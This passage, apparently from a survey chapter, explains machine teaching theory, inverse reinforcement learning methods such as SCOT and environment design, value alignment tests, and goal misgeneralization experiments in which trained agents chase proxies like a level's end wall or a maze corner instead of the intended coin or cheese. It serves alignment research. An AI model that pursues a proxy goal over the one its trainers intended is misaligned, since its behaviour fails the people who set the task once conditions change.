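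*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) proposes a general proof, but the proof does not work. It removes concepts in rounds and relies on the claim that in every class of VC dimension d, some set of d labelled examples fits exactly one concept. That claim would also imply that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension. Warmuth's class is a counterexample to the claim. Its VC dimension is 2, but no two labelled examples fit exactly one of its ten concepts.

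### Compressing a record of examples

Learning theorists also ask how few labelled examples are enough to recover the labels of the rest. Suppose 100 numbers are each labelled "yes" or "no" according to whether they lie in some unknown interval. Anyone who knows that the labels came from an interval needs only the smallest and largest "yes" to recover the other 98 labels, because every number between those two is a "yes" and every number outside them is a "no". For points labelled by whether they lie in a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, four examples are enough, one for each side.

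In a sample compression scheme, which Littlestone and Warmuth named in 1986, one party receives a set of labelled examples and keeps a few of them, sometimes with a short note. A second party uses only what the first party kept to produce a rule that fits every label in the original set. If a rule depends on only a few examples but fits hundreds of others, it will probably predict new examples well, because the other examples act as a test.

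The size of the scheme is the largest number of examples it ever has to keep. The sample compression conjecture is that this number need only grow in proportion to the VC dimension, d. For 30 years nobody could prove any bound that depended on d alone, and the first one, from Moran and Yehudayoff in 2016, was exponential in d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, proved that d² log² d examples are enough, up to a constant factor, with a note of about d log² d bits. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model found the result autonomously. The reconstructed rule is a weighted majority vote among concepts from the class. Most of the kept examples only determine which concepts vote, so the scheme doesn't need their labels. The others determine the weights. Whether a bound proportional to d is possible remains open.

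Compression resembles teaching, since a teaching set is a compressed description of a concept. But Mansouri and Zilles (2022) explain in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic in the VC Dimension* that a teacher compresses only whole concepts, while a compression scheme must also handle any partial set of examples. A teacher knows the right label for every item and can choose the most useful ones, whereas a compression scheme can keep only examples from the set it is given.

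Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that neither non-clashing teaching nor sample compression always needs fewer examples. In some classes, one example is enough to teach any concept without clashes, but the number a compression scheme must keep can be arbitrarily large. When every combination of five items is possible, two examples are enough for a compression scheme, but non-clashing teaching needs three. A teacher and learner who used that scheme for teaching would fail the Goldman–Mathias test, because the choice of which two examples to keep would work partly as a code.

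### What the minimums take for granted

All these teaching dimensions assume that the learner and the trainer share a list of possible concepts. Small additions to the list can make a lesson much longer. If the robot with ten toys also considers that two toys might belong in the box, "ball, yes" no longer identifies "only the ball" for a literal learner. The trainer has to add a "no" for each of the other nine toys, so the lesson grows from one example to ten. A recursive learner would still need only one, since it would expect a trainer who wanted two toys to point to both. If the trainer wants three toys and the list doesn't include any combination of three, no set of examples can teach the right concept.

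The list of candidate concepts usually has to be finite too. Moran and colleagues give the example of cut-offs on a number line, where each concept contains all the fractions below some fraction q. This class of concepts has a VC dimension of only 1, but no finite set of examples is a teaching set, because there is always another possible cut-off between q and the nearest example. A learner can get arbitrarily close to q without identifying it exactly. The same problem arises for reward functions whose values can be any number.

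The labels must also be correct. A minimal teaching set needs every example, so one wrong label can leave the learner with the wrong concept or with none that fits. If mistakes were independent and occurred at the 6.6% error rate of Ouyang and Frank's online workers, 29% of five-example lessons would contain at least one wrong label.

Finally, the teacher has to know how the learner will interpret the examples. For classical teaching sets, the teacher only needs to know the learner's list of candidate concepts and that the learner rules out any that don't fit the examples. For recursive teaching, the two must also rank the concepts in compatible ways, and for non-clashing teaching they may need to agree on an arbitrary convention, such as whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise.

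## Which training environments pin down a reward function?

No finite set of examples can exactly determine a reward function whose values can be any number, but a learner rarely needs the exact values. A delivery robot that knows grass is bad to drive on, and gravel at least three times worse, may already choose the right route through every garden on its round. The robot has seen enough examples if every reward function it still considers possible leads to the right behaviour. Whether this is true depends on where the robot has to act as well as on what its trainer has shown it.

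### Working back from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour, assumes that it scores well, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, noted that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same policy.

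Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reasons why an expert's behaviour may not pin down a reward function. If every outcome earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so a constant reward function explains anything an expert does. Multiplying all the rewards by ten, or adding five to each of them in a task that never ends, doesn't change the best policy. A learner can handle these cases by ignoring constant rewards and adopting a standard scale. The serious ambiguity comes from the environment (the maze's walls and rules of movement, but not its rewards), which may have given the expert no occasion to show a preference.

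In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities, while watching more journeys in the same maze can't. Suppose the agent then goes to y instead of x when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or 48%, as much as x.

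### A grid with one grey cell

To calculate with such preferences, researchers usually describe each state by a list of features, such as the colour of a floor tile, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and w holds a weight for each feature. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that the expert can expect to collect by taking action a in state s and then following its usual policy. If the expert chooses a when it could have chosen b, then

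w · [μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0

Each such inequality restricts the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the intersection of these half-spaces over every state and every rejected action. It contains exactly the reward functions under which the policy is optimal.

A half-space often expresses a trade-off. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same inequalities to choose demonstrations that teach people how a robot will behave. It gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that weighs path length against distance from the furniture.

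*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) works through an example on a grid of six cells. A robot can move up, down, left or right until it reaches the exit.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | exit (white) | grey | white |
| Bottom row | white | white | white |

The expert never enters the grey cell. From the top right it goes down, left along the bottom row and up to the exit, which takes four moves, although the direct route through the grey cell takes two. Let w₀ be the reward for a white cell and w₁ the reward for the grey one, with a discount factor of 0.9. The detour is at least as good as the direct route if

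w₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≥ w₀ + 0.9w₁ + 0.9²w₀

which simplifies to 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The other inequality that matters is w₀ ≤ 0, because a robot that enjoyed white cells would put off leaving. So white cells cost something (or nothing), and the grey cell costs at least 2.539 times as much. These two inequalities define the whole behavioural equivalence class, and a single demonstration from the top right reveals both.

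A demonstration that starts in the bottom middle cell reveals less. From there, the routes through and around the grey cell are the same length, so the expert's choice shows only that grey is no better than white. A learner could conclude that a white cell loses 1 point and the grey cell loses 2. It would then behave correctly from anywhere in the bottom row, but from the top right it would cut through the grey cell, because under those weights that route loses 3.61 discounted points instead of 4.10. If we draw each pair of weights as a direction on a plane, the weights consistent with the bottom middle demonstration span 45 degrees, compared with 21.5 degrees for the top right one.

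### Covering the half-spaces

A good lesson therefore consists of demonstrations that together produce every half-space the policy needs. Brown and Niekum turn this into a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. The items are half-spaces, and each demonstration is a set that covers some of them. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

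1. Find the best policy for the true reward function and calculate the expected feature totals for every action in every state.
2. Write down the inequalities that define the policy's behavioural equivalence class.
3. Remove each inequality that the others already imply, using linear programming.
4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting state and work out which of the remaining inequalities each one produces.
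5. Repeatedly add the demonstration that covers the most uncovered inequalities, until none is left.

An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes (2012) also picked demonstrations greedily, choosing those that most reduced the volume of the region of possible weights. This goes wrong when two actions are equally good. If the expert demonstrates both, the learner knows that their values are equal, which confines the weights to a flat slice of the space. A slice has no volume, so the algorithm stops, even if the slice still contains many different reward functions.

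Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was one state-action pair, meaning a cell and the expert's move from it. The learner then inferred a reward function. Brown and Niekum counted the cells in which the best policy for that function made a wrong move.

| Lesson | Pairs shown | Wrong moves | Seconds to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
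| Volume, 100,000 sampled points | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million sampled points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |
| Set cover, step 3 left out | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 |

The volume method's lessons were short because they ended too early. The random lessons are the fairer comparison with SCOT's because they were about as long. They led to fifteen times as many wrong moves as SCOT's did.

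SCOT chooses demonstrations greedily, so its lesson can be longer than the shortest possible one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of half-spaces it must cover. With 20 half-spaces, the limit is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6 times the minimum. Brown and Niekum instead state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest possible lesson. That bound applies to maximum coverage, a different problem in which the teacher has a fixed number of demonstrations and wants to cover as many half-spaces as possible. A greedy teacher then covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best choice would cover. The error doesn't affect the experimental results.

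### A learner that expects a good lesson

The learner in that experiment was a literal one. Brown and Niekum also built a pedagogical learner, which looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations both optimal and informative. It calculates the probability of a set of demonstrations D under a candidate reward function R as

P(D | R) ∝ P_info(D | R) × ∏ P(a | s, R)

The product on the right is the literal learner's entire calculation, with one factor for each move a that the expert makes in a state s. The added term is

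P_info(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap)

To find the gap, the program treats R as the true reward function and runs SCOT to design an ideal lesson of the same length as the actual one. It then measures how closely the half-spaces from each lesson match those of the full policy. The gap is the difference between the two measurements. A candidate loses probability if a good teacher of that candidate would have shown something more revealing. The constant λ sets how much the learner trusts the teacher to be informative, and when λ is zero the learner is literal again. The added term therefore accounts for the teacher's choice of demonstrations, as P(T | g) does for the choice of tasks.

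In a small example, the states form a row, and each is orange, white or black. The teacher gives one demonstration that fits several policies, and the literal learner rates them all equally likely. The pedagogical learner favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and both as better than white. If the teacher had preferred black to everything else, the most informative demonstration would have run from the far left to the far right, but the teacher didn't give that one.

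A larger test used a table with a bin in each corner. The reward function set the value of each bin, and the learner had to work out where a ball should go from each starting position. Across 50 random reward functions, the pedagogical learner needed fewer demonstrations than the literal one to reach the same accuracy. But SCOT chose the demonstrations, and the pedagogical learner assumes that its teacher is SCOT, so the result shows how much that assumption helps when it is true. A human teacher who starts with clear cases, as most did in the experiment on graspable objects, would leave a gap even under the correct reward function, and the learner would count that gap against the function.

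### What one environment can't reveal

So far the teacher has chosen demonstrations within one environment. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that using only one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, no matter how much feedback the teacher gives.

The example of the mouse and its cheese shows why. Suppose each state has two features, one for cheese and one for the top-left corner, and the true weights, in that order, are (1, 0). If the cheese is always in the corner, every path collects equal amounts of the two features, so the difference between any two paths' feature totals is a multiple of (1, 1). Adding (−1, 1) to the true weights changes no comparison between paths, because (−1, 1) · (1, 1) = 0. But the new weights are (0, 1), which describe a mouse that cares only about the corner.

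The general proof has the same form. Each environment has a span, which is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding the differences in feature totals between pairs of possible paths. If a second environment allows a difference outside the first environment's span, then some direction u is at right angles to everything in the first span but not to everything in the second. The weights w* + εu agree with the true weights w* on every comparison in the first environment, but they reverse at least one comparison in the second if ε is large enough and u has the right sign. For the mouse, a maze with the cheese away from the corner is enough, since a path to the cheese and an equally long path to the corner differ by a multiple of (1, −1).

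The result gives the exact limit that a curriculum places on what can be learned about the reward function. It covers four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, corrections to a path, and emergency stops.

Layout affects how much demonstrations reveal about the reward, even where the theorem doesn't apply. Larian and colleagues compare two small grids with the same white and grey features and the same true reward. Every reward function that fits all the optimal demonstrations in the first grid also fits those in the second, but some that fit the second don't fit the first. A robot that learns in the first grid can therefore safely move to the second, but one that learns in the second may fail in the first. They also sample 200 layouts of six cells. Some layouts confine the reward weights to a thin wedge, while others, usually those with more grey cells, leave a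 wide region.

### Environments first, then feedback

The theorem suggests choosing environments before demonstrations. Larian and colleagues propose an algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, that first lists every half-space that any kind of feedback could produce in any training environment. It then greedily picks environments until together they can produce every half-space on the list. Finally, it greedily picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments until the lesson produces every half-space on the list.

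The experiments tested the hierarchical teacher on 50 grids of 36 cells and 50 small mazes with lava. Each set included ten test environments that the teacher never used. A rival teacher gave the same amount of feedback but picked it at random across the training environments. Over ten repetitions with newly generated environments, the hierarchical teacher's pupils had no regret on the unseen grids and almost none on the unseen lava mazes. The rival's pupils had some regret in every case.

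The hierarchical teacher also used fewer environments than random teaching, so variety alone doesn't explain its success. With demonstrations, it needed an average of 4.3 environments in the plain grids and 5.5 in the lava mazes, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random teaching. With emergency stops in the lava mazes, it needed 12, because the learner can use a stop only to compare a path with its own continuation and learns little about other routes.

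Larian and colleagues also report that the hierarchical lessons covered every half-space on the list, while the random ones covered a small fraction. Full coverage by the hierarchical lessons was certain in advance, because the algorithm doesn't stop until it has covered every half-space. The regret in unseen environments is stronger evidence, though the same generator produced those environments and the training ones. In one set of example mazes, the average regret was still 0.188 after a lesson made only of emergency stops, whereas each of the other kinds of feedback brought it to zero.

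The best kind of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. In one small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible reward weights most at every feedback limit from 1 to 20, because the learner can infer from each demonstrated move that it is better than every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the weights further, because they can also rank two bad paths that no expert would take.

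### How many environments are enough?

A trainer who could build any environment would need surprisingly few to pin down a reward function. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the trainer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, with many pairs in each environment, and runs a knockout tournament to find the best state and the worst. In every other state, the trainer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The trainer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the value of that state. Each new environment lets the trainer adjust the odds for all the states at once, so measuring 100 states to within 1% of the full range would take about 21 environments.

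Real trainers can't make a robot jump between arbitrary places. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh could change the environment only by adding walls to a grid of 100 squares, one of which was worth 10 points and five worth 1. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with several settings of a standard inference method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average.

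Two environments can be enough to pin down a reward function if the expert sometimes chooses worse actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers experts who choose better actions more often, according to a known formula. The frequencies of their choices show how much better one action is than another, whereas a perfect expert's choices show only which is better. If the learner knows these frequencies in two suitably different environments, or in some cases in one environment under two discount factors, it can recover the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition that the two environments must meet.

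### When the learner chooses the environment

SCOT and its successor need a teacher who can write down the true reward function. Often people can perform a task well but can't do that, and then the learner has to choose where to watch them. In the method of Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner keeps a probability for each candidate reward function. For every available environment T, it finds the policy π with the lowest expected regret, and then asks for a demonstration in the environment where even that policy does badly:

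choose T to maximise min_π E_R[regret of π in T under R]

E_R is the average over the candidate reward functions. This rule ignores uncertainty about states that no sensible policy would visit, because that uncertainty causes no regret. It also avoids impossible mazes, where every policy fails equally, so regret is zero.

In one test, an expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava, and the learner could place obstacles. After three mazes of its own design, the learner had found all three goals. A learner that watched the expert in one fixed maze found only the nearest goal, since the expert had no reason to go anywhere else. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some had no route to any of them.

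Careful choice helped less consistently in tasks with continuous movement. The learner watched 50 demonstrations and then acted in ten new environments with different walls, gravity or body shape. In the table, the expert scores 100 and a random policy scores 0.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
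| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

In the maze and with the simulated swimmer, chosen environments worked better than random ones. In the other two tasks, random environments did about as well as chosen ones, and both did much better than a single environment. Giving more demonstrations in a single environment brought no significant improvement in the maze. Inferring a reward function isn't always worthwhile, since copying the expert's moves worked better for the swimmer than any inferred reward.

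*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks those that would reduce its uncertainty most. It is guaranteed to learn a transferable reward at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments it has to choose from.

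### Demonstrations that follow the learner's mistakes

SCOT prepares its whole lesson in advance. A teacher who can watch the learner's progress may do better. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, have the teacher pick the demonstration with the highest value of

∏ π_teacher(a | s) / π_learner(a | s)

where the product runs over the moves in the demonstration. The ratio is high for behaviour that comes naturally to the teacher but that the learner would be unlikely to produce. For one common type of learner, they prove that the number of demonstrations needed to get within ε of the target grows only with log(1/ε), under some technical conditions. The teacher doesn't have to know how the learner updates its policy.

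The experiment used a simulated road with eight types of task, from an empty motorway to lanes with stones, pedestrians or police. The adaptive teacher's pupils learned faster than those taught with SCOT or with demonstrations in random order. The teacher concentrated on skills the pupil lacked, and returned to a mastered skill when the pupil got worse at it.

A difficulty filter mostly shows what the learner can already do, but this ratio also depends on what the teacher would do. A demonstration of overtaking therefore suggests to the learner that it currently overtakes in the wrong way, not that overtaking matters more to the teacher than the skills the teacher has stopped demonstrating.

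### Testing what a robot has learned

The same geometry applies to testing a robot after training. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) design a test of whether a robot's reward function would lead it to behave as a person wants. The test uses strict inequalities, which require the robot to prefer each right action to each wrong one. Checking only that the robot's weights lie in the behavioural equivalence class of the person's policy isn't enough, because a robot whose weights are all zero satisfies every inequality of the form "at least zero", yet is indifferent between all actions and might do anything.

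Such a test can be very short. On a simulated island where the goal is worth 50 points, each step on land costs 1 and each step in water costs 50, two questions are enough: would the robot rather finish than wander on land, and would it rather walk on land than in water? In a simulated driving task, where the program had to learn the person's values from their preferences, a pilot test with real people gave the correct verdict on robots 72% of the time.

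Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to check whether a robot is aligned in every environment with the same states and reward function, whatever its walls or rules of movement. Checking takes fewer environments than inferring the reward function because the tester already knows it. But the proof assumes that the robot consistently maximises some reward function and that the tester can see its entire policy in both environments. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in particular states, no test can establish exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time.

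### Missing features and mistaken demonstrations

Nearly all of these methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the teacher and the learner share. On the simulated road, driving in the high-occupancy vehicle lane earns 1 point, but loses 5 if police are present. Separate weights for "lane" and "police" can't express this, so Yengera and colleagues gave their learner a nonlinear reward function. Adding a feature for the combination would also work, but the designer would have to think of including it.

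A missing feature is harder to notice. If the mouse's list includes the corner but not cheese, and the cheese is always in the corner, the corner fully explains every demonstration. Brown and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that a neural network can learn complex features from data, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person does and ask for help. Here, such a robot would detect no problem until the cheese moved. If a feature never appears in training, like the lava that Alice forgot, training puts no constraint on its weight.

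The teacher must also be nearly perfect. If the expert in the six-cell grid makes one mistake and walks from the top right through the grey cell, the key inequality reverses, and the learner infers that the penalty for grey is at most 2.539 times the penalty for white. A Bayesian learner can allow for occasional mistakes, but it needs other demonstrations to outweigh the bad one, which a lesson with no redundancy doesn't include.

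## Why do learners settle on the wrong goal, and can the choice of tasks prevent it?

A program that infers rewards from demonstrations keeps a set of candidate reward functions, so it can detect when several still fit. A neural network trained directly by reward keeps no such set, and training simply changes its policy until it scores well. When two goals earn the same scores on every training task, something other than the scores determines which one the trained policy pursues.

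### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of learners settling on the wrong goal. The researchers trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The game generates new layouts, so the program had to learn to run and jump in general. But during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program still ran skilfully to the far right and generally ignored the coin.

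Counting coins understates this failure, because a character running through a level often touches the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small lead may come only from the trained program's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

The training levels varied a great deal, but the position of the coin did not. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels, the program went for the coin much more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. A maze experiment was less encouraging. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the program learned to go to that corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the program still relied on location until the region was quite large.

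A proxy goal can also be a means to the intended one. In another maze, the program earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the program still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

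One training run can produce two different proxies. The CoinRun program had two parts, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. If the actor had also been aiming for the wall, it would have stopped there.

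In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) said that a program misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it has the abilities that the intended goal requires but behaves consistently with some other goal. This definition doesn't require reinforcement learning or any representation of a goal inside the program. In their main example, a program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner showed it the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the program followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses and would have lost nothing by standing still.

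A trainer can easily leave something out without noticing, as a second example shows. In a grid with apples to collect and monsters to avoid, shields earn no points but protect against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained a program on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left it with fewer apples. A program trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. The first program had earned points for apples and never for shields, so the feedback distinguished the two goals. But a policy that overvalued shields lost so few points in 25 steps that training did little to correct it.

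### Simple policies first

Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxies are often easier to learn, either because they depend on simpler features or because success comes more often, as with keys compared to chests. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a mathematical account of the first reason. They analyse an idealised Bayesian learner that spreads its belief over policies. To a first approximation, it favours the group of policies with the lowest value of

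n × regret + λ × log n

where n is the number of episodes so far and λ measures the complexity of the policies. When n is small, a simple policy can win despite its regret. As n grows, the first term grows faster than the second, and the learner switches to a more complex policy with less regret.

Suppose "go to the corner" has a λ of 10 and an average regret of 0.1, while "go to the cheese" has a λ of 40 and no regret. The learner then switches to the cheese after about 2,300 episodes. If the cheese is away from the corner only a tenth as often, the average regret of going to the corner drops to 0.01, and the switch comes after about 31,000 episodes. Making the distinguishing tasks rarer therefore delays the intended goal more than proportionally, in this case by a factor of about 13 when they are ten times rarer.

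Real networks don't learn by Bayes' theorem, so Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on a network that learned to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The network first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could do so on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each transition, its regret fell sharply and its estimated complexity rose. The network therefore pursued the proxy for a while even though plenty of tasks distinguished the proxy from the true goal.

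### Which feature becomes the goal

When several features of the training tasks predict reward equally well, it is hard to guess which one a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour matters more than shape. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more.

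Brown and Young's study is much larger and also bears on the order of tasks. They trained 108 networks to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve had one goal, and the other 96 had a first goal followed by a second. Each of these networks had trained with only one object in the maze. Brown and Young tested it on 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Its choices were surprisingly consistent. They fitted a single score for each object to some of the pairs, and these scores predicted which object the network would choose more often in about 90% of the other pairs.

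Features of the first goal often kept their value after training on the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model inspired by theories of associative learning in animals. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and each stage of training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a target. The table shows a simplified version in which all features are equally noticeable and the target is 4.

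| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, red is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, so less of the total has to come from the ring's shape. By this arithmetic, the network values a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, even though the ring was its most recent goal. If the two goals share no feature, the order in which they are taught makes no difference.

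The full model fits a different salience for different features and allows for the network confusing some of them. It used the same 57 fitted numbers for all networks, including 190 more trained under other conditions, and predicted choices better than any alternative Brown and Young tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages came close, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young also used the same design for all the networks and ran each training sequence only once.

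### What a good average allows

This matters only because training can stop before the policy is perfect. The few errors that a nearly perfect policy still makes may come from a wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how rare the distinguishing tasks must be for this to happen. Let α be their share of the training tasks, and scale the scores to run from 0 to 1. Suppose training could find any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every task.

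The proof constructs the policy. On ordinary tasks, anything optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so the policy loses nothing. On a distinguishing task it can lose at most 1, the full range of scores. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.

Suppose the best policy scores 0.9 in every maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.9 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't, so it averages 0.891 in training. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it can stop with this mouse still going to the corner every time. But if the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of the mazes after training, the mouse's average falls to 0.045.

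If 5% of the training mazes were distinguishing mazes, the same mouse would average 0.855 and fail. But a mouse that went to the corner in only a fifth of those mazes, and to the cheese in all the others, would lose 0.009 and still pass. Adding distinguishing tasks therefore reduces the errors that training can leave uncorrected, but doesn't necessarily eliminate them.

The theorem shows what can happen, but it does not predict which of the many policies scoring within 0.01 of the best a network will learn. That depends on factors the theorem leaves out, such as the bias toward simple policies.

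### Judging a policy by its worst task

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training a policy to minimize its worst-case regret, the largest gap on any task between its score and the best achievable score, instead of maximizing its average score. An adversary searches for the tasks where this gap is largest, and the policy trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has a worst-case regret of 0.9, whether the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in ten or one in a billion.

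Their second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best possible average after training, whatever the mix of tasks. The proof has three steps:

1. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy takes the best route in every maze. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each maze.
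3. Its average regret over any mix of mazes is then also at most ε.

If ε is 0.01, the mouse must score at least 0.89 in every maze of the example. The converse also holds. A policy within ε of the best for every possible mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε, because a mix can consist of a single maze.

The guarantee covers only the tasks that the adversary can choose. If mazes with water exist but the adversary can't generate any, the mouse may do anything when it meets water. The theorem also limits only how much return a policy loses, so a mouse could still prefer the corner wherever the detour reduces its return by less than 0.01. And if the adversary falls short of the highest regret by δ, the bound rises to ε + δ.

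An adversary that selects mazes for low scores would be much less useful than one that selects for high regret, because it could choose unsolvable mazes, where scores are low but regret is always zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, under most conditions about 80% of the mazes it kept were unsolvable, compared with 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The mice didn't learn to solve even easy mazes.

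### Three mazes

No program can check every maze for regret, so the experiments used two approximate methods. One stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly, replacing them as it samples new ones. The other also makes small random edits to the stored mazes and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary random sampling in three settings. Distinguishing tasks made up between 0.001% and 10% of the mazes sampled.

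| Setting | Ordinary maze | Distinguishing maze | Share at which random sampling worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, randomly trained mice did well in ordinary mazes and badly in distinguishing ones. They kept their skills, since they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

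The regret-seeking methods mostly worked at lower shares of distinguishing mazes. In the corner setting, all of them succeeded at 1%. When the method that edits mazes was given the exact regret, it succeeded in all three settings at every share above zero, including one maze in 100,000. It needs to sample only a few distinguishing mazes. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on these mazes, so the method keeps them and fills its store with variations.

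The edits in these experiments changed walls and starting positions but never turned an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, so when the share of distinguishing mazes was zero, there were none to multiply. When the researchers also allowed edits that moved the cheese at random, the method prevented misgeneralization even at a share of zero. That result depended on the trainer's control over what could vary.

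Training longer on random mazes was a poor substitute for regret-seeking methods. In the dish setting, when distinguishing mazes made up 0.1% of the total, the mice gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of random training didn't match what most regret-seeking methods achieved in 200 million.

The thresholds in the table are specific to these experiments. In CoinRun, a 2% share of distinguishing tasks was largely enough. In the dish setting, the mice received the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers marked the dish in six grids and the cheese in only one to make the network more likely to learn the proxy. When the dish appeared in just one grid, even random sampling was fairly robust at low shares of distinguishing tasks. The number of distinguishing tasks a trainer needs therefore depends on how prominent the proxy is in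 the network's input.

### When the regret estimates are wrong

In the keys-and-chests maze, one regret-seeking method did worse than random sampling. This editing method had worked everywhere with exact regret, but here it had to estimate regret from experience. Its estimate was the highest score the mouse had ever achieved in a maze minus the mouse's latest average score there.

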